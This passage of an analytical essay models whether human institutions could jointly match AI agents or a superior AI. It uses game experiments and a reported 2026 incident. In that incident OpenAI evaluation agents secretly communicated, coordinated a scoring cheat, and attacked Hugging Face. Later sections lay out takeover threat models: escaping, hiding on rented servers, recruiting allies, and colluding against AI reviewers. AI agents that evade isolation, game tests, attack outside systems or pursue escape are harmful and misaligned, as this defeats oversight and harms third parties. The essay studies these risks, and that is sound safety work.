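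| Coordinate | Coordinate | mk | 1,000 |
| Free-ride | Free-ride | mk² | 10,000 |
| Coordinate | Free-ride | (mk)² | 1,000,000 |

When the hundred copies coordinate, they become ten times as hard to match if the weak players also coordinate, and a hundred times as hard if they don't.

These formulas assume that every copy wants its side to win. Copies have the same training, but each may have its own task or user, so one copy's success may be worth nothing to another. We can only find out by observation whether they help one another anyway.

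### Free-riding in public goods games

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven AI agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, regardless of who had contributed. With all seven in one pool, a token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent would give nothing. If everyone gave everything, each would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

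Each round, the agents could also choose between a pool whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a pool without that option. In the table, a free rider is an agent that gave five tokens or fewer in a round. The human figure comes from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, whose design the study adapted.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
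| People | 18.3 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, cooperate less than other models. However, o3-mini's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, although at the highest setting two thirds of contributions were 15 tokens or more and 30 percent were five or fewer. The relevant finding here is that cooperation rates differed greatly between models. The rates are out of date because newer models have since replaced all of these.

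*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with people in a two-player game where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners kept changing. Qwen's agents always cooperated. With changing partners instead of a fixed one, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent.

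People have less reason to be generous to someone they won't meet again. Most of the models behaved almost the same whether or not they would meet their partner again, so their cooperation looks more like a tendency left by training than a calculation about future rewards. Such agents could cooperate without a long shared history, but they might also keep giving to partners who exploit them.

AI agents are also more alike than people are. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes a simulation in which 92 percent of Claude agents, 95 percent of Nova agents and all the Llama agents behaved as the same cooperative type. In laboratory tests, roughly 30 percent of people free-ride. However, the human figure comes from a different game, and the simulation contained no conflict between individual and group interest, so it is evidence that the agents behave alike but not that they are generous.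 In a group of people, the generous members can make up for the free riders, whereas a group of near-identical agents is more likely to be all generous or all free riders.

Cooperation within a group can also harm people outside it. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) placed agents in a game about sharing a network and in a Cournot market, where rival firms decide how much to produce. The agents tended to cooperate instead of settling at the Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and did not present the game as zero-sum. Firms in a Cournot market cooperate by producing less, which raises the price for customers. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) cite other work in which AI agents divided up a market without being told to.

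### Copies and mixed teams

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) describes an experiment close to a group contest. Six agents running on the same model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. One version had no teams, and the other two split the agents into two teams of three. In the second version, agents played only against the rival team, and the team with more points won. The third combined the first two, so agents played both team-mates and rivals and had to pursue high personal and team scores.

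With two of the three models, Qwen3 and Phi4, agents cooperated most when team competition was combined with repeated interaction. Tonini and Galke take this as support for the theory that people cooperate more under group rivalry and repeated interaction together than under either alone. The third model, Cogito, cooperated more with team competition alone, which they think may reflect a poorer understanding of the game.

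The result is weaker evidence about effort in a contest than it might seem. The overall cooperation rate includes matches against rivals, which made up nine of the 15 matches in the combined version, and an agent that cooperates with a rival gives the other team points. Neither team was stronger than the other, and no team mixed different models.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026), a set of games for five agents, does include mixed teams. In one game, the agents collect apples, but some of them also have to clean, which benefits everyone. A team of five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 collected the most. When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it did among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except the Opus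 one.

In another game, the agents could exhaust an orchard by picking too much. The mixed team exhausted it as fast as the teams of the other four models did, and far earlier than the Opus team. One restrained member could not save the orchard because the others picked what it left.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams of three. All six scored lower on coordination than their members had averaged in teams of identical models, with a mean gap of 3.3 percentage points. Most scored higher on the basic tasks, which need less teamwork. Scores also depended on which model had which role, so poor role assignments may explain part of the gap. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that cooperation built on repeated play weakens when the players differ.

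Copies do not always treat one another as allies, however, because their goals can matter more than their common origin. In a survival simulation in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents instructed to prioritize their own survival and reproduction classed others of the same type as their most dangerous competitors. In one run, such an agent attacked another for about six rounds in a row while the victim tried to negotiate with a coalition of agents instructed to act morally. The coalition ignored the victim and later eliminated the attacker.

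The experiments suggest that copies of one model with compatible goals can be treated almost as a single player. Models from several companies look more like an ordinary alliance, in which the most cooperative member may do most of the work. But the teams had only three to seven members, and the designers had decided in advance which members could deal with each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

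In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

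Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They worked together to find a general method of getting a passing score anyway, and most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Such a method would have been a public prize, since any agent could have used it, including those that hadn't helped find it. With linear costs, theory predicts that nearly all the agents would leave the work to others.

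METR noticed no free-riding of this kind, though a small fraction of agents kept to their own tasks. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined it. To get results that would help the rest, some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances. The agents also divided the work. One agent issued about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

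However, agents often had little to lose by contributing, for example when their own task was impossible and much of their budget was unused. Agents recruiting volunteers for risky experiments looked for those with little budget left or those that had apparently already spoiled their chances. Some agents hesitated when they had more to lose. One tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, and another cancelled its own because of the risk to its task.

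Self-interest also explains much of the participation. When METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 21 showed a wish to help the others. These agents were more like allies who want the same public prize than like altruists.

About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They kept working for days because they had read about a second check that would catch them. OpenAI was not using that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The mistaken belief spread through the agents' messages along with their discoveries.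 Their similarity was a drawback, because more than a thousand independent agents might have included several that doubted the check and tried the cheat anyway.

The agents also interfered with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that some had blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

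It is unclear how far the behaviour would extend to other agents. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication resulted from training some agents to work in teams, so similarity between copies may not be the main cause. METR's data cover only agents that used the message board, so the proportion of all agents willing to cooperate is unknown. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The agents also never had to divide a prize, and human alliances tend to break down when they do.

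### How the two companies responded

AI-assisted monitoring alerted Hugging Face to the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

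Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. Most agents had already stopped running by then. METR could not find out why, so the defenders' actions may not be the only reason the attack ended.

OpenAI had warnings much earlier. One of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June also led staff to such a board, but they decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents had been using, which happened to erase their messages. The people in charge of that repair did not understand the board's significance, and agents soon set up another.

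A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the evaluation runs. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later, about seven weeks after the first team's observation. By contrast, more than 50 agents were sharing information within a few hours of the first message on the new board. The company had the information it needed but did not combine it in time, much as a crowd of chess players can fail to choose the right move even when some of them have found it.

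### Joint action by laboratories and governments

Companies and governments make some contributions to AI safety regardless of what others do. Other contributions depend on what rivals do, and some are promises that nobody can enforce. A promise of any kind requires little of whoever makes it until keeping it means giving something up.

After the incident, OpenAI accepted delays to its own work without waiting for competitors to do the same. It says it locked away the research model and delayed major training runs, and Axios reported in late August that it was still pausing some work and holding back its next model, Astra. But a company that has lost control of its own systems has selfish reasons to stop, and the delay was short, since Astra's release began on 3 September.

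OpenAI also let METR and Redwood staff spend six days on its premises, where they studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis, but it set the scope and could remove confidential details. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions in drafting the report.

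Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it changed this policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a company that stops while its rivals are close behind may lose its position without slowing the field much. But if every company adopted the same rule, at most one could be required to pause at any time, and none would be when the leaders were level.

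In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, only endorsed the essay.

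Matching is a good sign for an alliance because each company can tell its investors that its main rival bears the same burden. But evaluators are the cheapest of the three proposals. A slower pace would cost the companies far more and would work only if most of them took part. Within days, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

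The White House Accord of 29 September has more members and weaker obligations. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump and agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and it has no legal force. As in the models of treaties between states, a signatory that broke it could still damage its reputation, but only if outsiders found out, which depends largely on whether the auditors can publish what they find.

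Governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. This promise too is unenforced. It does not commit either government to restrain its own companies, and four days after the announcement Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

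A working channel could still be valuable. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI took another four days to realise that the agents were its own. Two governments that suspected each other of such an attack would have more reason to conceal what they knew and more to lose from a delay.

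## Whether human institutions together could match a more capable AI

The companies and governments that responded to the Hugging Face attack faced agents they could still switch off. Suppose instead that 200 equal institutions, roughly as many as there are countries, face one AI that can resist them and has a capability ratio of k = 100. The prize is public and everyone values it equally. The formulas for free-riding groups give the institutions these chances of winning:

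| Behaviour of the institutions | k = 100, r = 1 | k = 100, r = 2 | k = 1,000, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully coordinated | 67% | 80% | 17% |
| Free-riding, quadratic costs | 12% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Free-riding, linear costs | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

At r = 2 with linear costs, the formula is only a rough guide because the players have to randomise. One institution then occasionally fights on behalf of the rest, and the chance is about 0.5 percent rather than 0.01 percent.

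Nobody has measured k or r for a contest of this kind, and k may vary by task. An AI might be a thousand times as productive as a government at finding software flaws but no better at guarding a border. These figures are therefore useful for comparing assumptions, not as forecasts. At r = 1, for example, institutions that free-ride against k = 100 do slightly worse than institutions that coordinate against k = 1,000.

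### Intelligence and power

Arguments that human institutions would lose often start with a comparison between species. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk, argues that the world's chimpanzees would lose to humans even if they united and matched us in number. It also compares a superintelligent AI to the chess player Magnus Carlsen. Ordinary players can predict that Carlsen will win, even though they cannot predict his moves. The website says this reasoning works only where there are many possible strategies to search, but argues that the real world has plenty. For example, a superintelligent AI could combine making money, hacking computers, persuading people and designing weapons in one plan.

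Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose". Their online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with such AIs "a dicey affair".

If the comparison with chimpanzees holds, no finite k describes the contest, because no number of chimpanzees would invent a rifle. Adding institutions would then make almost no difference.

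Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that such comparisons should instead measure power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people owe their power to knowledge and tools. Prehistoric humans had nearly the same biology as modern ones but could not alter the planet's climate. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl regards corporations, democracies and religions as already superintelligent because they can do things that no individual can. An AI would therefore have to outdo whole institutions, which is a much higher standard than outdoing a clever person.

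Narayanan and Kapoor also think games give a misleading picture. Machines dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, but most real tasks do not. In other fields, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people may already be near that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, k is close to 1 in both fields. Both predictions are testable. Even if the one about persuasion holds, an AI could still pay people to do what it wants.

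This reply is weak because an AI can use tools and organisations too. It could learn from the same libraries and buy from the same factories as people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on preventing capable AI from gaining power, through measures such as monitoring, automatic shutdown and giving each system only the access its task requires. They exclude military AI from their analysis. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they see no need to imagine a world further ahead than the one they describe, because they reject a "fast takeoff". They mainly explain why k might stay low, and say less about what institutions could do if it reached 1,000.

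### Copies and resources

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He assumes that a system with human-level skills takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 per second to run. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers. In his view, the outcome depends on how the AIs' total number and resources compare with those of humans.

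His starting numbers favour humans, provided that humans cooperate. Suppose the copies coordinate, each is as able as one person (k = 1), and they face five billion people with quadratic costs at r = 1. The people's chance of winning depends on how they organise:

| Organisation of five billion people | 300 million copies | 3 billion copies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone coordinates | 94% | 63% |
| 200 equal states coordinate internally but free-ride on one another | 54% | 11% |
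| Everyone decides alone | 0.02% | 0.002% |

States therefore already provide much of the coordination. If all five billion people decided alone, about 71,000 coordinated copies would be enough for even odds, but if people acted through 200 states, it would take about 350 million. The remaining free-riding is between states, and it matters more as the number of copies grows.

Copies also multiply the advantage of a more capable AI. Ten coordinated copies with k = 100 each are equivalent to one AI with k = 1,000 if their efforts add up. Against them, the 200 coordinated institutions' chance of winning falls from 67 to 17 percent.

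All this assumes that each AI has as many resources as each of its opponents. At the start, however, humans own almost everything, including the computers on which the AI runs. Suppose the 200 institutions spend all their resources and an AI with k = 100 controls 0.1 percent as much as they do. At r = 1, the institutions then win 91 percent of the time. If the AI's holdings grow to just 1 percent of theirs, the odds are even, and at 10 percent the institutions win only 9 percent of the time.

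The obvious way to use this advantage is to switch off the AI's computers. Karnofsky accepts that this possibility would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would find some property safe from shutdown. They could pay or threaten people to rent servers, or make a company's own servers appear to be doing ordinary work. They could then buy more hardware, build factories and develop weapons. Each step takes time and leaves some trace, so his argument is stronger if the institutions are slow to notice or cannot agree on what they have seen.

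### AI on the human side

The institutions could also use AI themselves. If AI tools made each of them ten times as effective without helping their opponent, k would fall from 100 to 10. At r = 1, their chance of winning would rise from 67 to 95 percent if they coordinated and from 12 to 59 percent if they free-rode with quadratic costs. Doubling each institution's effectiveness would help a free-riding group more than doubling the number of institutions, raising its chance from 12 to 22 percent rather than to 17 percent.

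Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders in particular, because defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Restricting AI too tightly could therefore deny defenders help that determined attackers would still have.

Karnofsky objects that nearly all AIs, including the tools people use for protection, might share goals that conflict with human ones and wait for a chance to act together. Assuming the free-riding institutions would have no chance after such a betrayal, the tools in the example would still improve their overall odds unless the probability of betrayal exceeded 79 percent.

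In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that people can make collusion between AIs very difficult. Collusion becomes harder when there are more systems, they differ more, and they have less communication and fewer repeated dealings with one another, especially if a single defector can ruin it. He proposes that some systems compete to suggest plans and others compete to find flaws in them. People would choose among the plans, specialised systems would carry out the steps, and further systems would check the results.

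Suppose a dishonest plan fails if any of 20 AI reviewers reports it, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one reports it is 88 percent if they decide independently, but only 10 percent if they are copies that always decide alike. The July agents, most of them copies of one model, found a way to communicate even though OpenAI meant them to work alone. Drexler's conditions therefore have to hold in practice as well as in the design.

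Critics of this approach reply that systems much cleverer than their designers would see that they could all gain by cooperating, and might do so without communicating, by predicting one another's decisions. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes Yudkowsky's expectation that such AIs will avoid costly conflict, ideally by reading one another's code and adopting shared goals that give appropriate weight to each AI's own. The post also gives reasons to doubt that this will work so neatly. An AI's goals may not fit into an explicit formula, and an AI might lie about which code it is running. These doubts are reasonable, but AIs may not need a perfect agreement to cooperate against people, since human allies cooperate with much less.

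Rival AIs could also be partners for human institutions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, suppose that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of being ruled by one that shares its values. If many survive, about a tenth of them share human values, and people may gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the outcome with many AIs, but warn that people could become casualties of a long war between them.

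Millidge (2026) thinks several AIs are more likely than one, partly because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If k grew only with the square root of an AI's computing power, for example, an AI with a hundred times as much computing power as its rivals would be only ten times as capable, and a coalition could more easily offset its lead. Millidge expects AIs to form coalitions against any AI that threatens to dominate. But such a coalition need not include people. As in balance-of-power models, the other players have no reason to protect a weak player that brings them nothing.

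### Acting before the threat is obvious

Suppose k starts at 25 and doubles every year, while the 200 institutions stay the same. With quadratic costs and r = 1, their chances are:

| Year | k | Free-riding | Fully coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 36% | 89% |
| 2 | 100 | 12% | 67% |
| 4 | 400 | 3% | 33% |
| 6 | 1,600 | 1% | 11% |

Institutions that waited four years and then coordinated perfectly would have worse odds than if they had fought at the start without coordinating at all.

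In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) finds a similar effect of delay in a model of two economies that compete in AI. The leader can spend its earnings on more hardware and can learn from wider use of its systems. The follower catches up in some simulations, but in others a modest early lead becomes overwhelming. Action by the follower achieves much more while the gap is small. Once the leader's AI is rapidly improving itself, even strong measures generally fail. The result supports acting early, but it does not show how early a coalition against an AI would have to act, because the model's contest is between economies and Sytsma assumes that people remain in control of AI.

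Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat timing as a race. In their basic model, the first powerful AI defeats the second if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. For human institutions, the lag can stand for the time they need to recognise the threat. If an AI needs 60 days to prepare an attack and they need 49 days to recognise it, they have 11 days to organise a defence. OpenAI took about seven weeks to connect its first warning to an attack by its own agents, and it had direct access to the evidence. The model leaves no room for luck, so it resembles an all-pay auction in which a day's delay can be decisive.

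Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they will give people enough time. He notes that rebels often avoid isolated, hopeless attacks but join in quickly once they think others will. AIs might similarly behave well until they could win together. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and usually test it on less important work first. A system that ignored its users' wishes would fail those tests. A deceptive system might pass, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

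oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is an ordinary tool. Slow adoption gives institutions time to prepare, but it doesn't ensure that they will know how to control what they have adopted. It also gives AI time to spread through the economy, which would make switching it off more expensive.

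### One unguarded institution and separate deals

The institutions' task is harder still if the AI needs only one of them to fail. If each of the 200 independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping its AI contained, the chance that all of them succeed is only 13 percent. If each has a 99.9 percent chance, the figure is 82 percent. As the blogger xuenay (2016) points out, more AI projects make it more likely that at least one fails to contain its AI, even if none is careless. A world with many AIs, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider safer than a world with one, may therefore carry this extra risk.

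Whether one failure is enough depends on what the other institutions can do afterwards. If the 200 institutions, each still 99 percent reliable, could survive up to five failures, they would succeed 98 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience. They would strengthen the defences that protect possible targets, such as screening orders for dangerous biological material, rather than rely on every AI behaving well.

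Karnofsky doubts that the damage would stay limited, even in a world that had deliberately kept the number of AIs small. Anyone can rent computers, so a single escaped AI could earn money and make copies of itself, a risk he describes with Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". To survive several failures, the institutions would have to find such an AI before it multiplied, which may mean controlling who can rent large amounts of computing power.

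An AI might also persuade an institution to leave the alliance. If one of 200 coordinated institutions withdraws, the group's chance of winning when k = 100 falls from 66.7 to 66.6 percent. Withdrawing barely lowers the institution's own chance of survival and saves it all the effort it would have contributed. If half of the institutions withdraw for this reason, the group's chance falls to 50 percent, and if three quarters do, it falls to 33 percent.

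A member that actively helps the AI could do much more harm. A government could protect the AI's servers, give it legal ownership of factories or lend it an army. Karnofsky mentions that AIs could recruit allies honestly, by telling them that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat those who help them better. The Tlaxcalans misjudged how strong their Spanish allies would become, but they at least kept some of their privileges.

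An institution that understands the danger has good reason to refuse a deal with the AI, because nobody could enforce the AI's promise after it had won. But an institution that expects the others to accept may decide that a doubtful promise is better than none. The alliance could discourage such deals by detecting them early and by agreeing publicly on how it would respond to a member that made one.

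### Whether a winning AI would hold back

The promise would be easier to believe if keeping it were in the AI's own interest. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that it might be. The AI he considers gives no weight to human welfare and wants to acquire resources, such as zinc that people mine.

If governments can punish theft at a cost lower than the harm it does, the AI trades. If they cannot, but people can move to the territory of a rival AI, it takes only part of what they have so that they will stay. If people are trapped, a patient AI still only taxes them, leaving them enough to keep working. Even an AI with only one chance to take something may do better by paying in advance, since it cannot steal goods that nobody has produced yet. The worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares too little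 about the future.

Suppose a trapped population would lose $100 billion worth of metal if the AI took everything this year, and would then produce only $10 billion worth a year for it to seize. If it took $40 billion a year instead, people would keep working at the old rate. Let δ be the value the AI places today on a dollar next year. By Thompson's condition, it prefers taxation if

δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

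or if δ is at least two thirds. He expects δ to be high because software has no natural lifespan. An AI that expects its makers to replace it within a year might be much less patient.

The most serious objection is that the AI may not need people. Another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, predicts that the AI will most likely consume the Earth for its resources and wipe out humanity in the process. In the example, the AI might also have the option of replacing the miners with machines, which would yield nothing in the first year and $60 billion a year afterwards. It would then prefer replacement to taxation if its δ were above two thirds, and would prefer to take everything at once if its δ were below two thirds. With these numbers, taxing is never the AI's best option, so its patience no longer protects people.

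Thompson answers that an AI with better uses for its own capacity would leave mining to people, even if it could mine more efficiently. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a surgeon who types well still hires a typist. But the principle does not guarantee that people's work is worth the land and energy they use. If machines could produce more with those resources, an AI that can take the land has a reason to remove the people.

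Thompson also treats humanity as one player. Suppose the AI takes $10 billion worth of goods from one of 200 institutions, and punishing the AI would cost $15 billion. The victim will not pay that much on its own, and the other 199 have lost nothing. By robbing each in turn, the AI could take $2 trillion in total, although the group could have afforded to punish it the first time. His sanctions therefore depend on cooperation that the institutions may lack.

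Even if his argument succeeds, people survive as the subjects of what he calls a rational autocrat. They would still have lost the contest, though they would suffer less from losing. Expecting mild treatment could also weaken the coalition before the contest, because its members would have less reason to fight.

### Whether survival is a public prize

If the AI would kill everyone or no one, survival is a public prize, and the allies have no winnings to divide. This reduces Olson's free-rider problem but does not remove it. With quadratic costs, 200 free-riding institutions win 12 percent of the time against an AI with k = 100, compared with 1 percent for a private prize of the same total value.

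The calculations so far assume that both sides value winning equally. If each institution instead valued winning 50 times as much as the AI did, relative to the cost of effort, the institutions would have even odds with quadratic costs, despite free-riding.

Free-riding can disappear if the stakes are high enough. Suppose costs are linear, and the AI and each institution have equal, fixed budgets. If each institution values survival at 900 times its budget or more, it will want to spend everything even when the others already do. The institutions then win 67 percent of the time at r = 1, the same as if they had coordinated. A government facing the certain death of its whole population might well value survival that highly.

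But few governments would be certain that an AI was hostile. One that put the chance at 1 percent would have to value survival at 90,000 times its budget before it spent everything. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning we do not yet know whether the true risk is above zero. Institutions that agree with them will contribute little, however much they value survival. Disagreement about the danger may therefore weaken an alliance more than selfishness does.

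The prize is also partly private. A company that builds a more capable AI keeps the profits but shares the risk with everyone else, so it has reason to continue even without an offer from the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as a challenge separate from takeover by the AI itself. If the alliance wins, whoever controls the remaining AI may dominate the others. Members who expect this have a reason to compete with each other, and they may hold back effort or secretly keep their best systems.

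### One contest or many

A break-even number makes sense only if there are two recognisable sides and a prize that one of them wins. One expert, in an answer published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, describes other ways people might lose. People could lose control without noticing and dwindle over a generation. Or some governments and companies might keep control of their own AIs but fail to protect people from war and pollution caused by others.

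Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Kasirzadeh's distinction between a decisive takeover and an accumulation of smaller harms that gradually weakens institutions. They expect the more serious dangers to come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends, although they doubt that these dangers are existential. If they are right, members of the supposed coalition would be doing some of the damage. They would have no attack to unite them, and each would gain from the same uses of AI that it was asking the others to give up.

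Even a deliberate takeover would probably involve several contests. If people had to win 50 of them, with a 99 percent chance in each, they would win them all only 61 percent of the time. But an AI might also need to complete several steps, such as escaping, finding safe servers, earning money, recruiting allies and building weapons. If it had an 80 percent chance at each of these five steps, and failing at any one would stop it, it would succeed 33 percent of the time.

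But if the AI could try again after each failure without anyone learning from it, five attempts would give it an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The institutions' chances therefore depend on whether they notice failed attempts, tell one another about them, and close the routes the AI used.
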